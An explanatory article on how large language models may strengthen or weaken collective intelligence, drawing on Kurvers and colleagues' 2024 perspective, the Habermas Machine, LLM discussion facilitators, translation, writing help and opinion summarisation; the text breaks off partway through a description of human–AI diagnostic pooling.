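# Ralf Kurvers and co-authors on how large language models could strengthen collective intelligence

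## What did Kurvers and his co-authors say language models could do for groups?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to reach better answers or decisions than its members would alone. A pub quiz team has it when five friends together score higher than the best of them would have alone. Researchers also study this in medical teams, on forecasting platforms and in online communities such as Wikipedia. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they have had to ask how collective intelligence changes when people can consult a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and process language. In September 2024, a team of 28 researchers described the benefits and dangers in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. One of them was Ralf Kurvers, a behavioural biologist in Berlin who had by then spent about ten years measuring when several doctors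 diagnose better than one.

### Talking and counting

The quiz team can settle a question through deliberation, a discussion in which people exchange reasons and information before they decide. One member remembers that the river runs through Vienna, another objects that two rivers do, and the team rules out a wrong answer. The team can also use aggregation, which means combining separate judgments or opinions into one result, for example by averaging, voting or summarising. In this case, each member writes down an answer without conferring, and the team hands in the most common one.

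Combining judgments improves accuracy because independent errors, which do not tend to occur together, can cancel out. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. Adding voters brings the majority closer to certainty of being right if each voter is right more often than not, but makes it less likely to be right if each is wrong more often than not. Averaging numerical estimates works similarly. The review *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* includes the classic case, in which Francis Galton collected many people's guesses at the weight of a farm animal and found that their average was within 1% of the true weight.

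Averaging a group's estimates loses most of its benefit when the members' errors are not independent. If n people make errors that average out to zero, each with variance σ² (a measure of how large the errors typically are), and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, then the error of the group's average has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding people shrinks only the second term. At a correlation of one half, a crowd of any size is no better than two people whose errors are independent. Ten people who all ask the same language model the same question may be in roughly that position.

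Anita Williams Woolley, a co-author of the 2024 article who studies teams at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the term collective intelligence more broadly. In Ross Dawson's *Collective Intelligence Compilation* (2025), a podcast episode, she defines it as a group's fairly stable ability to solve a wide range of problems. In her studies, the intelligence of individual members did not directly predict how well they coordinated and built on each other's contributions. If so, a tool that changes how people work together could change what the group can do without making any member smarter.

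### From fish to doctors to text

Kurvers studied animals before he turned to human groups. After a doctorate in ecology at Wageningen, he worked on fish at a freshwater institute in Berlin. In 2015 he joined the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where he heads the research area on collective intelligence. Since 2019 he has also been a principal investigator at Science of Intelligence, a Berlin research cluster. Medical diagnosis suits his questions because doctors can judge a case separately and later tests can show who was right.

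In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), Wolf, Krause, Kurvers and colleagues combined radiologists' separate readings of mammograms, either by majority or by a quorum, which meant recalling a patient once a set number of readers would. The combined decisions caught more cancers than single radiologists did. Kurvers then led a follow-up using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. As the Max Planck Society reported in *Diagnoses*, the group beat its best member only when the members were about equally accurate. When their abilities differed too much, patients were better off with the best doctor alone. This matters when adding a language model to a group, since the model may be far better or far worse than the people in it.

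Unlike those tasks, which had only a handful of possible answers, general diagnosis has thousands, and doctors write them in their own words. In *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) used 1,333 cases from an online training platform, each with independent diagnoses from ten people, who ranged from medical students to senior physicians. Their software matched each written diagnosis to a standard catalogue of medical terms that groups synonyms, so that "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" counted as one answer. A person's first choice earned one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point, and the totals determined the group's ranking. Single diagnosticians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 46% of cases, compared with 76% for groups of ten.

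That is a large gain, but it took a lot of engineering, and the software still had to discard 13% of the diagnoses because they matched no entry exactly. Numbers and votes are easy to combine, but groups mostly produce sentences, which are hard to combine. This probably explains some of the field's early interest in language models.

*How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) began at a research retreat at the Max Planck Institute in May 2023. Five or six people formed a working group there and decided to look at language models as a product of collective intelligence, a tool for it and a threat to it. They then contacted others working on similar questions, and the group grew to 28. Jason Burton, then an assistant professor at Copenhagen Business School, led the work. The co-authors included people from Google DeepMind, Princeton,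 MIT and Stanford, and from organisations outside academia such as Nesta and the Collective Intelligence Project. Kurvers is the twenty-first listed author, and all 28 jointly make the claims that follow.

### The proposed benefits

The Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models* lists better access first among the benefits the authors describe. People who struggle to write in the language of a discussion may well stay out of it, and the group then doesn't hear what they know. A model that translates their comments or tidies up their drafts lowers this barrier, so that people from different backgrounds can take part on equal terms. Better access is good in itself, but it raises collective intelligence only if the newcomers know something the others don't and the group uses it.

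Kurvers and his co-authors also expected models to speed up generating ideas. A company looking for product ideas can gather a crowd and collect its suggestions, which takes time and money, or it can query a model and get a list almost at once. In the *Collective Intelligence Compilation*, Burton calls querying a model "a distilled form of crowdsourcing", because developers train it on text that countless people wrote, then refine it by asking people which of several responses they prefer. But crowds are useful for ideas because their members think differently, and Burton acknowledges that groups using language models often produce more uniform work than groups without them, even when people word their prompts differently.

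A model can also bring helpful information into a discussion. Deliberation helps because people know different things, so a model could change the outcome by supplying a fact nobody in the group knew at the right moment, or by raising a good objection. Burton especially likes using models as devil's advocates, but in his experience the user has to ask for honest criticism because a model tends to agree by default.

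Summaries of differing opinions are meant to help when there is more to read than people can take in. Carnegie Mellon University, in *New Paper Co-authored by Tepper School Researchers Articulates How Large Language Models*, describes an online forum where thousands of people contribute to a solution and a model turns their contributions into one workable plan. No participant could read every contribution, but if a model can, a group could grow without its discussion getting worse.

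Burton describes a language model as a new aggregation mechanism. A model can condense a large body of text into a short one, much as a vote reduces many preferences to one result. I think this is the article's most consequential idea, because it would extend aggregation from ballots and estimates to arguments.

In a vote, however, everyone knows that each ballot counts once, and anyone can recount them. When a model condenses a thousand comments, nobody can tell from the summary how much weight each one received or whether a minority's objection was left out.

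Language models could help groups find consensus on questions where positions can't be averaged, such as how a city should use a park. A model can draft a text that people who disagree can still accept, marking where they agree and where they don't. Co-author Michiel Bakker of Google DeepMind had already worked on training models for this purpose, a line of research that also produced an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine.

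Kurvers and his co-authors also warn that people may stop contributing to shared resources such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, and that models trained on online text may leave out minority views and create a false sense of agreement. The second risk is closely tied to two of the benefits, because missing minority views would be hardest to notice in a summary or a consensus statement.

### What would count as evidence

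The benefits Kurvers and his co-authors describe are proposals, some with earlier research behind them. The article is a perspective, a type of paper in which researchers argue from existing work, and they ran no new experiment for it. Hoving (2024), in *Enhancing science education, communication and collaboration*, a guide from the publisher Springer Nature, distinguishes perspectives from primary content, which reports original research. The Lamarr Institute, in *How Large Language Models Affect Social Collaboration*, and the Max Planck Society both call the article a study, so a reader could easily mistake the proposals for findings.

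Burton had described a suitable test in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Algorithmic Amplification for Collective Intelligence*. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the new tool, then compare a measured outcome. In an experiment of his own, online workers in networks of 16 forecast near-future events, such as whether the United States would rejoin the Paris climate agreement by a given date. Over four rounds, they saw their neighbours' forecasts and reasons. The links between people stayed fixed in the control networks. In others, an algorithm changed the links, and one version connected people with middling forecasts to people with extreme ones. On average, discussion made the collective forecasts more accurate under that version and less accurate in the fixed networks. The algorithm was not a language model, and Burton grants that the setting was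 artificial. But if discussion alone can make a group less accurate, comparing a group before and after it uses a tool will not isolate the tool's effect.

A stiffer comparison gives the model's job to a person. If a group decides better after reading a model's summary, perhaps any competent summary would have helped, and the model's contribution is that it costs less. That would be worth having, but it is a claim about price. For the five proposed benefits, the tests look roughly like this:

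| Proposed benefit | Comparison | Outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and writing help | Mixed-language groups with the model, without it, or with a human interpreter | Who contributes, and whether the group's decision improves |
| Faster idea generation | Groups with and without the model, working for the same time | Quality of the ideas, and how much they differ across the whole group |
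| Information for discussions | Groups with the model, without it, or with a human adviser | Accuracy of the final answer |
| Summaries of opinions | A model's summary and a person's summary of the same comments | Whether contributors, minorities included, recognise their own view |
| Help in finding consensus | A model's draft statement and a human mediator's | Agreement before and after, and how the minority rates the text |

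Success on one of these outcomes does not imply success on another. In the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Burton points out that promoting consensus could reduce accuracy where only one faction acknowledges the truth. If a group agrees more after using a model, that is evidence that the model promotes consensus, but not that the group now knows better.

When a question does have a right answer, researchers should also compare the group with the model working alone. A group that simply copies a strong model may become more accurate, but it does no better than the model, which is one of its contributors, so it falls short of collective intelligence as defined above. Kurvers made that comparison in his later experiments with doctors and language models.

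## Can a language model help a group discuss and agree?

Kurvers and his co-authors proposed that language models could, among other benefits, help groups find consensus. A large test of this appeared a month after their article, in which a language model wrote statements for groups of people who disagreed. Other researchers have since put models into live group chats as facilitators, which steer how a group discusses, for example by summarising or prompting quiet members, without supplying the answer. A model could be good at writing an acceptable statement but poor at steering a conversation, or the reverse.

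### Writing a statement the group can accept

Michiel Bakker, one of the 28 authors, is also joint first author of the test. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the Habermas Machine, which they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They modelled it on a kind of mediator who meets each party privately before proposing a text, so the members of a group never talk to each other. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure takes about 15 minutes:

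1. Each member of a group of about five writes a short opinion in private, with reasons.
2. A language model takes in all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, going by what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winning drafts.
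5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member criticises the chosen statement in private. The system uses the criticisms to write new versions, the members rank those, and each then chooses between the best original and the best revision.

The voting rule matters because some of the 16 drafts a model writes will be nearly identical. Suppose three of five members want a gradual change, and three drafts propose one in slightly different words. The other two members favour a single draft that opposes any change. If everyone had one vote, the first three members might each pick a different draft, and the opposing draft would win with two votes. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. Each of the gradual drafts then beats the opposing one three to two, so one of them wins.

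The research involved 5,734 UK residents, but only 439 of them, in 75 groups, took part in the comparison with human mediators. The researchers picked one participant per group at random to mediate, taught them how to write a good group statement, and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement to the person's 56% of the time, a modest margin. Neither could revise their statement after criticism. The machine had been trained on the statements and rankings of more than 2,000 people, and it needed seconds to write a statement, while the human mediators needed minutes. The experiment did not compare the machine with professional mediators.

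The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements. When the researchers adjusted for length, participants still agreed more with the machine's. A separate panel of 155 raters found its statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or at including the minority view.

The round of criticism helped, as members in three sets of groups chose the revised statement over the original about two times in three. People might prefer a statement just because they had put effort into it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which some of the new statements came from a version of the system that had not received the criticisms. Members still ranked the statements that drew on their criticisms higher.

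The researchers measured agreement by asking members, before and after, whether they agreed with a claim such as "Taxes are too high". A group's score was the gap between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed, so a group split four to one scored 60 points and a unanimous group scored 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. In 75 other groups, members read and rated each other's opinions but got no common statement, and their scores did not change.

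But in the rounds that human mediators won, views converged about as much as they did with the machine. The benefit may come from the procedure itself, in which somebody turns private opinions into a common text. If so, the machine helps mostly by making the procedure fast and cheap.

Minorities influenced the group statements at least in proportion to their size. The researchers placed every opinion and every statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree" and estimated how far the minority had pulled the statement towards its side. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their estimated weight was 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The method is rough, since the positions it assigns to opinions match people's own ratings only moderately well (a correlation of 0.64). People's own views, however, shifted slightly more often towards the majority. In rounds that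 began with a disagreement, the majority camp grew roughly 30% of the time and the minority camp 20 to 26% of the time.

The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. Participants again became less divided. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

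### Is agreement the right goal?

Critics of the Habermas Machine mostly object to its purpose rather than dispute these figures. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that the designers built a system to move people towards agreement, then treated that movement as evidence that deliberation had worked.

Nicolás Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that they also misread Habermas. On his reading, people who discuss something in earnest have to be open to agreeing, because otherwise each is only trying to get their way. That openness is a condition for the discussion, not its purpose, so a good discussion can end in disagreement. He also points out that the members only write twice and rank twice, and never have to defend a reason to someone who rejects it. In his view, deliberation should give people grounds to change what they want, whereas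 the machine is used to find the text that best satisfies what they already want.

His claim that the system adds up everyone's expected satisfaction, as a utilitarian would, fits less well because it describes a 2022 predecessor. The Habermas Machine counts rankings, so a member gains nothing from feeling more strongly than the others.

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, grants that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe thinks optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in how they communicate with one another. Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a more testable complaint in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM: the researchers never measured whether members came to trust or respect each other more.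 The members may simply have found a wording they could all accept.

The system's makers concede much of this. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge Sætra's point that people who never meet may miss out on the trust and empathy that develop face to face. They add that in large groups, the search for endorsement could produce short, bland statements. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who write non-standard English, and members could misstate their opinions to pull the result their way. The paper isn't a reply to Palomo Hernández and Volpe, because a version from August 2025 predates their articles, but it does address consensus. The makers say that "common ground" can include a text that sets out where the group agrees and where it differs, and that any text is a proposal people are free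 to reject.

That is a fair but incomplete answer to the charge that the machine forces people to agree. The system can write that a group is split, but members see that statement only if it does well in the predicted vote. Tessler and colleagues report that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement. The system still selects statements that people are likely to endorse, which may be exactly what a city wants when it has to settle on a plan for its park. But it does no fact-checking, so a misinformed group may get a misinformed statement that everyone in it likes.

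### Steering a live discussion

A group can have all the facts it needs and still choose badly, because people tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with a hidden-profile task, where each member holds different facts and the group can find the right answer only by pooling them. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 138 groups of three.

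Each group used a text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member saw six ratings for each candidate, four that everyone saw and two that nobody else saw. The right candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings when the group combined all ten, but each member's own six pointed to a different person. All three members earned a bonus if they unanimously picked the right candidate.

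The facilitator was a language model, GPT-5, with no access to the ratings or the answer. When someone posted a message, the model scored how much each of three moves would help, from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a member who had gone quiet, or playing devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message of that kind. In 46 groups everyone saw the facilitator's messages, in another 46 each member had a private facilitator, and the remaining 46 had no facilitator.

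| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose correctly | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Private facts mentioned about the right candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Repetition of facts everyone had | – | 52% less | 38% less (not significant) |
| Messages agreeing on a candidate | – | 57% more | 59% more |

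Groups without a facilitator did about as well as if they had picked one of the three names at random. Both kinds of facilitator improved the results a lot, in somewhat different ways. Private facilitators reduced repetition, while the shared one drew out more of the facts that only one person had, though most of those facts still never came up. Groups with a facilitator did not send more messages, and their members did not contribute more evenly. Participants liked the shared facilitator better. Some of those with private facilitators disliked that each member got different messages.

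The clearest change under both was that people said more often that they agreed. This makes the headline result harder to interpret, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the gain may come from groups in which two members already had the answer and the third came to agree with them. That would still be useful to a hiring committee, but it is a smaller achievement than finding an answer that no member had seen.

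Córdova and colleagues compared groups that had the model as facilitator with groups that had no facilitator, because most groups don't have one. A person making the same three moves might have done as well or better. In an earlier experiment they mention, a model and ordinary participants did about equally well as facilitators. Groups with the model shared more information but did not reliably make better decisions. The size of the new effect is also uncertain because there were so few groups. The odds of a correct decision were 2.7 times as high with a facilitator of either kind, but the margin of error runs from 1.2 to 6.3.

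A facilitator probably has less to offer when no one in the group has information the others lack. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide donation money among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. In the larger of their two experiments, 225 groups each held three five-minute discussions: one without a facilitator, one with a model that mainly summarised, and one with a model that stepped in when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons. Neither model significantly increased agreement. There was little room for an increase, since the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement at the end of its first discussion.

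Members were no happier with a facilitator either. After each round, they rated their satisfaction at 4.5 out of 5 whether or not they had a facilitator, and rated feeling heard at 4.4 with one and 4.5 without. Yet when the researchers asked at the end which round they had liked best, members favoured the ones with a facilitator, and many explained that it had made sure everyone was included. But in the transcripts, turns were no more equal with a facilitator, and people took slightly fewer of them, 14 per discussion instead of 15.

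The facilitators did change how the money was divided. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the more interventionist model than in discussions without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising model. Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the models kept restating the splits that members had proposed, so one person's unusual suggestion could become the number everyone else worked from. They had not planned this analysis, and some differences across nine charities would be expected by chance, but this one is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

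There was no correct way to divide the money, so the shift was not an error. Still, a facilitator should leave the outcome to the group, and these facilitators changed it while appearing only to keep the discussion in order. Tessler and colleagues looked for a similar influence in the Habermas Machine and found no evidence that views shifted towards the side its statements favoured.

Participants' complaints suggest that many language-model facilitators talk too much. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) began with 432 conversations led by language models following hand-written instructions, which they call "expert facilitators". Participants found them rushed and pushy, said they couldn't "read the room", and complained that they followed up with one or two people and neglected the others.

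A language model then used the transcripts and the participants' feedback to write 53 rules for a better facilitator. Many are about keeping quiet, for instance during a fast exchange or just after one member has asked another a question. The rules also favor asking questions over suggesting numbers, because a number could anchor the group's decision, as seems to have happened with the charities.

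In 462 conversations with new participants, the facilitator that followed these rules spoke 25% less often, and the friction people reported fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. The groups did not get better results. Unanimous agreement on a charity fell from 88% to 84%, and valid deals in a negotiation game fell from 85% to 77%, though neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because Liu and colleagues ran the two versions one after the other with different people. Every group had a facilitator, so people might have got on just as well without one.

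## Can more people take part and still be fairly heard?

Jason Burton, who led the 2024 article, describes a trade-off in how many people join a discussion. Every extra person may know something the others don't, and people who take part in a decision share responsibility for it. But more people also make more noise, and at some point nobody can follow what everyone is saying. The experiments with facilitators used groups of three, and the Habermas Machine wrote statements for groups of about five, while a city that wants to consult its residents has to deal with thousands of people.

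The political scientist James Fishkin adds political equality to the problem, meaning that everyone's voice counts the same. He describes a trilemma in which a democratic process has to trade off equality, mass participation and deliberation. Tessler and colleagues give an example of achieving each pair without the third. A mass vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but it doesn't require discussion. An online forum lets anyone join the discussion, but organised interests can dominate it. Fishkin's own Deliberative Polls offer equal voices and real discussion, but only to small numbers of people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, say a typical citizens' assembly has 50 to 200 people.

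Burton and his co-authors hope that language models can ease this trade-off by translating and helping people write, so that more can take part, and by condensing what they say. If the models bring in more people but fail to condense their contributions, no more people will be heard than before.

### Translation

AI translation is already common on digital participation platforms. People Powered's *Using AI during a participatory process, part 1* reports it on 19 of 30, more than any other AI feature. Human translators are generally more accurate, but many programmes can't afford them.

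There is much less evidence about what it does for a group. In *Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication* (2026), 25 pairs of a native and a non-native speaker worked on joint tasks while an AI tool with translation helped the non-native speaker talk. The tool made the non-native speakers more confident and less anxious and reduced their workload, especially if their command of the language was below average. In *LINC* (2025), Gautam and Jasim built a tool that transcribes and translates a meeting and summarises it afterwards. Six teams of three tried it in a mock research meeting, then said in surveys and interviews that they had understood more and found it easier to contribute.

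These findings are mostly about how people felt. In the charity experiment, people also praised the facilitator for including everyone, though speaking turns were no more evenly shared. Feeling more able to speak is a good start, but it doesn't show that someone spoke more or changed what the group decided.

The city of Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg used AI translation in a 2026 citizens' assembly of 40 randomly selected residents. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry (2026), whose organisation, DemocracyNext, helped design the assembly, describe it in *Deliberation in Europe’s Most Multilingual Country*. The facilitators first mixed languages at each table and had people translate for one another. This slowed the conversation, and some members hesitated to speak. After the first session, the facilitators grouped the tables by language instead.

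A phone on each table ran Dembrane, a platform that transcribed the discussion and drafted an analysis of it. Members corrected the draft, and the platform could then translate it for the rest of the assembly. One facilitator who spoke no French followed the French-speaking tables this way. Human interpreters still translated the plenary presentations. Language groups learned what the others knew largely through translated summaries, so they would have missed a lot if a summary had been poor.

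MacDonald-Nelson and Terry believe the assembly was more representative than any single-language process could have been, though they had no single-language assembly to compare it with. They mainly credit the city's decision not to choose a working language. The city sent 10,000 invitations in five languages, which it could have done without a language model.

Translation can also lose part of what a speaker means. In one test in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o read speeches from the European Parliament and predicted how each speaker would vote. It was right 84% of the time with the original speeches, but only 76 to 78% of the time with machine translations. Newer models may lose less. The loss could well be larger in languages with little text to train on, though evidence on those is limited.

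Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, faced a related problem when they needed a model to write statements in Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic. They tried instructions and examples in English, in the target language, and in a mixture of the two. Native speakers, who didn't know which version was which, always preferred the statements produced by the version entirely in their own language. Including people on equal terms therefore required someone to write instructions and examples in each language, rather than relying on a translation feature.

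### Writing help

The best data on writing help come from science, where researchers publish mostly in English and papers are easy to count. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They found each author's first abstract with the word patterns of a language model, then compared the author's output before and after it with that of similar authors whose abstracts had no such patterns.

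Output rose for every group, but not equally. It rose by 43 to 89%, depending on the preprint collection, among researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, and by 24 to 46% among those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. A name is a crude guide to someone's first language. The study also can't establish that the models caused the increase, because a researcher having a productive year is more likely to post the paper that reveals the use of a model.

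In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) estimated what share of sentences in more than two million biomedical papers came from AI. From 2021–2022 to 2023–2024, the share grew by about 10 percentage points in papers from China and 3.5 points in papers from the Netherlands, where people speak English very well. Across all countries, however, it grew only two points more in non-English-speaking countries than in English-speaking ones, once the researchers controlled for other factors.

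The people who would gain most from writing help seem to use it more, but they have not caught up. Liu, He and colleagues found that the gap in output between the two groups of countries narrowed modestly as authors used more AI. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites Kwon and Yang's finding that the growth in computer science publications did not close the gap between native and non-native speakers. Native speakers can use the same tools. The gains may also differ between men and women. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) cites work by Tang and others in which male researchers' output rose more than female researchers' output.

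Submitting more papers doesn't necessarily bring more influence. Kusumegi and colleagues checked which preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to do so if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers could once judge partly from good English how much care had gone into a paper, but they no longer can. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers may rely more on an author's reputation and institution instead. If so, newcomers could have more trouble getting their papers taken seriously, even as submitting them becomes easier.

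Official language can shut out native speakers too. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that adapts texts for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. The project found that 92 to 96% of the sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. One of its models turns "life expectancy at birth" into a plain sentence about how long babies born in Scotland can expect to live.

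But AI may also discourage some people from taking part. Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. They hadn't seen what a model would produce, so some might change their minds if they did.

No study appears to have directly tested whether a language model helps mixed-language groups, by randomly giving one to some groups and not to others, then measuring who contributed, whether they brought in knowledge the group lacked, and whether the group's decision improved. Even leaving AI aside, language in multilingual citizens' assemblies is understudied, according to Verhasselt (2026) in *Exploring the (e)quality of a multilingual citizens' assembly*.

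### Condensing what people say

Researchers have tested summaries more thoroughly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions have two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five are open, such as how to improve tipping.

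Five language models summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. One was representativeness, or how well a summary captures the opinion of an individual contributor. The raters had not contributed to the summaries, so they were judging how well a summary of other people's opinions covered their own.

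The researchers then trained a small model to predict such ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models against every opinion being summarized. Its scores correlated at about 0.5 with people's ratings, much better than the 0.2 of the best general-purpose model they tried as a judge, but still only moderate. The results below are this model's estimates of how people would rate the summaries.

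The 18 models averaged between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stayed about the same up to 300. The researchers conclude that the models fail to make use of larger sets. A more favorable reading is that contributors to a set of 300 were, on average, represented as well as contributors to a set of 100, though some may have been represented worse.

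The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would do good or harm, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. The first definition covered people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. For the second, software placed opinions with similar meanings close together and picked out those with few close neighbours. On tariffs, it did this separately for people who were positive, negative and neutral. As a control, the researchers also picked opinions at random, in the same proportion as the software had, and compared them with the rest.

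| How the researchers picked the opinions | Gap in representativeness, tariffs | Gap in representativeness, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors said they differed from most people | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software found the opinion unusual | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |
| At random | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The random groups show that the gaps don't come from comparing a small group with a large one. When the researchers applied the software's definition to all ten questions, the average gap was 0.036, against 0.001 for random groups.

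The researchers rescaled the ratings so that one point on the original five-point scale equals 0.125. The largest gap, 0.08, is therefore a little over 0.6 of a point, and the average, 0.036, is about 0.3. Someone with an unusual opinion would typically rate the summary slightly lower than other people did. Still, the largest gap is about as big as the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models. Choosing a better model would not remove the gap, because every model showed one. The same average could also come from a summary that covers every unusual opinion a little less well or from one that covers most of them and drops a few entirely.

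The two definitions of a minority picked out mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. One person who wanted more data before judging the tariffs felt alone in this view, though many others had written much the same. Another held the rare view that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, but didn't feel like a minority. In a vote, a minority usually means the smaller camp, which neither definition measures. The Habermas Machine's developers did compare camps and found that minorities had at least proportional influence, but in groups of about five.

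Part of the gap may come from the scoring model. It learned from ordinary ratings, so it may give low scores to unusual opinions even when a summary includes them, and the random control can't rule that out. The study also had no summaries written by people. Any short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave something out, and a civil servant with a deadline might leave out more. The paper's introduction also names order bias as a problem, meaning that a model gives more weight to opinions in certain places on the list. When the researchers tested two models for this, an opinion's place made no consistent difference.

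### Letting contributors check the result

A summary of 1,000 opinions may even contain some that nobody expressed. To make the summary easier to check, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A city could split 1,000 residents into 100 online tables of ten, have the AI write a statement for each table, then combine the statements ten at a time until one remains. Residents could check their own table's statement, which is short enough to compare with what they remember. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this approach needs testing. One risk is that a view held by one person at every table, 100 people in all, could disappear in the first round.

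Konya and colleagues tried another kind of check in 2024, in a dialogue organised with the Alliance for Middle East Peace. About 120 peacebuilders took part in its joint phase: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They wrote statements in Hebrew, Arabic or English, which software translated immediately, and voted on a sample of one another's statements. An algorithm estimated the remaining votes and selected statements mainly by their support in whichever group liked them least. If 95% of one group agreed with a statement but only 40% of another did, it scored 40. This kept the largest group from deciding the result.

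A language model merged the selected statements into a few clear ones, keeping the participants' wording where it could. Native speakers reviewed these, and then everyone voted on them without AI. All five resulting demands to world leaders won at least 90% agreement in every group. An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages came first.

This is about the closest the evidence comes to evaluating language-model summaries in a real consultation, and Konya and colleagues call it a case study rather than research. The participants already worked for peace, there was no comparison group, and the procedure selected statements because they were likely to win agreement. The final vote shows that the model had not attributed to people views they didn't hold, but it can't show which opinions were missing, because people could vote only on the statements in front of them. An opinion that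 mattered greatly to one group but not to the others would never have reached the vote.

However well a model summarises, people still need time to read, write and vote. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, tried to address this with AI agents that interview their users and then join online deliberations while the users are away. Opinions that the agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for those written after interviewing the user about the topic, where identical texts score 1. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic. But if the agents mostly write what the underlying model would have written anyway, each new participant adds little new to the group.

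## Do people and models together reach better answers and ideas?

In most of the experiments so far, people supplied the opinions and a model summarised them or steered the discussion. A model can also contribute its own answer, which makes the group a hybrid collective, one whose result combines the judgments of people and AI systems. Kurvers has helped test two ways of forming such a group.

### Doctors and models in one ranking

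Kurvers is a co-author of the larger test, in which Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, extended his 2023 method for pooling doctors' written diagnoses. They took 2,133 case descriptions from an online medical platform, with 40,762 diagnoses by physicians, and gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses in order. Doctors and models never saw each other's answers. Software combined them afterwards in three steps:

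1. As in 2023, it matches each diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, SNOMED CT. Exact matching worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, the software now picks the entry closest in meaning, so it no longer has to discard any.
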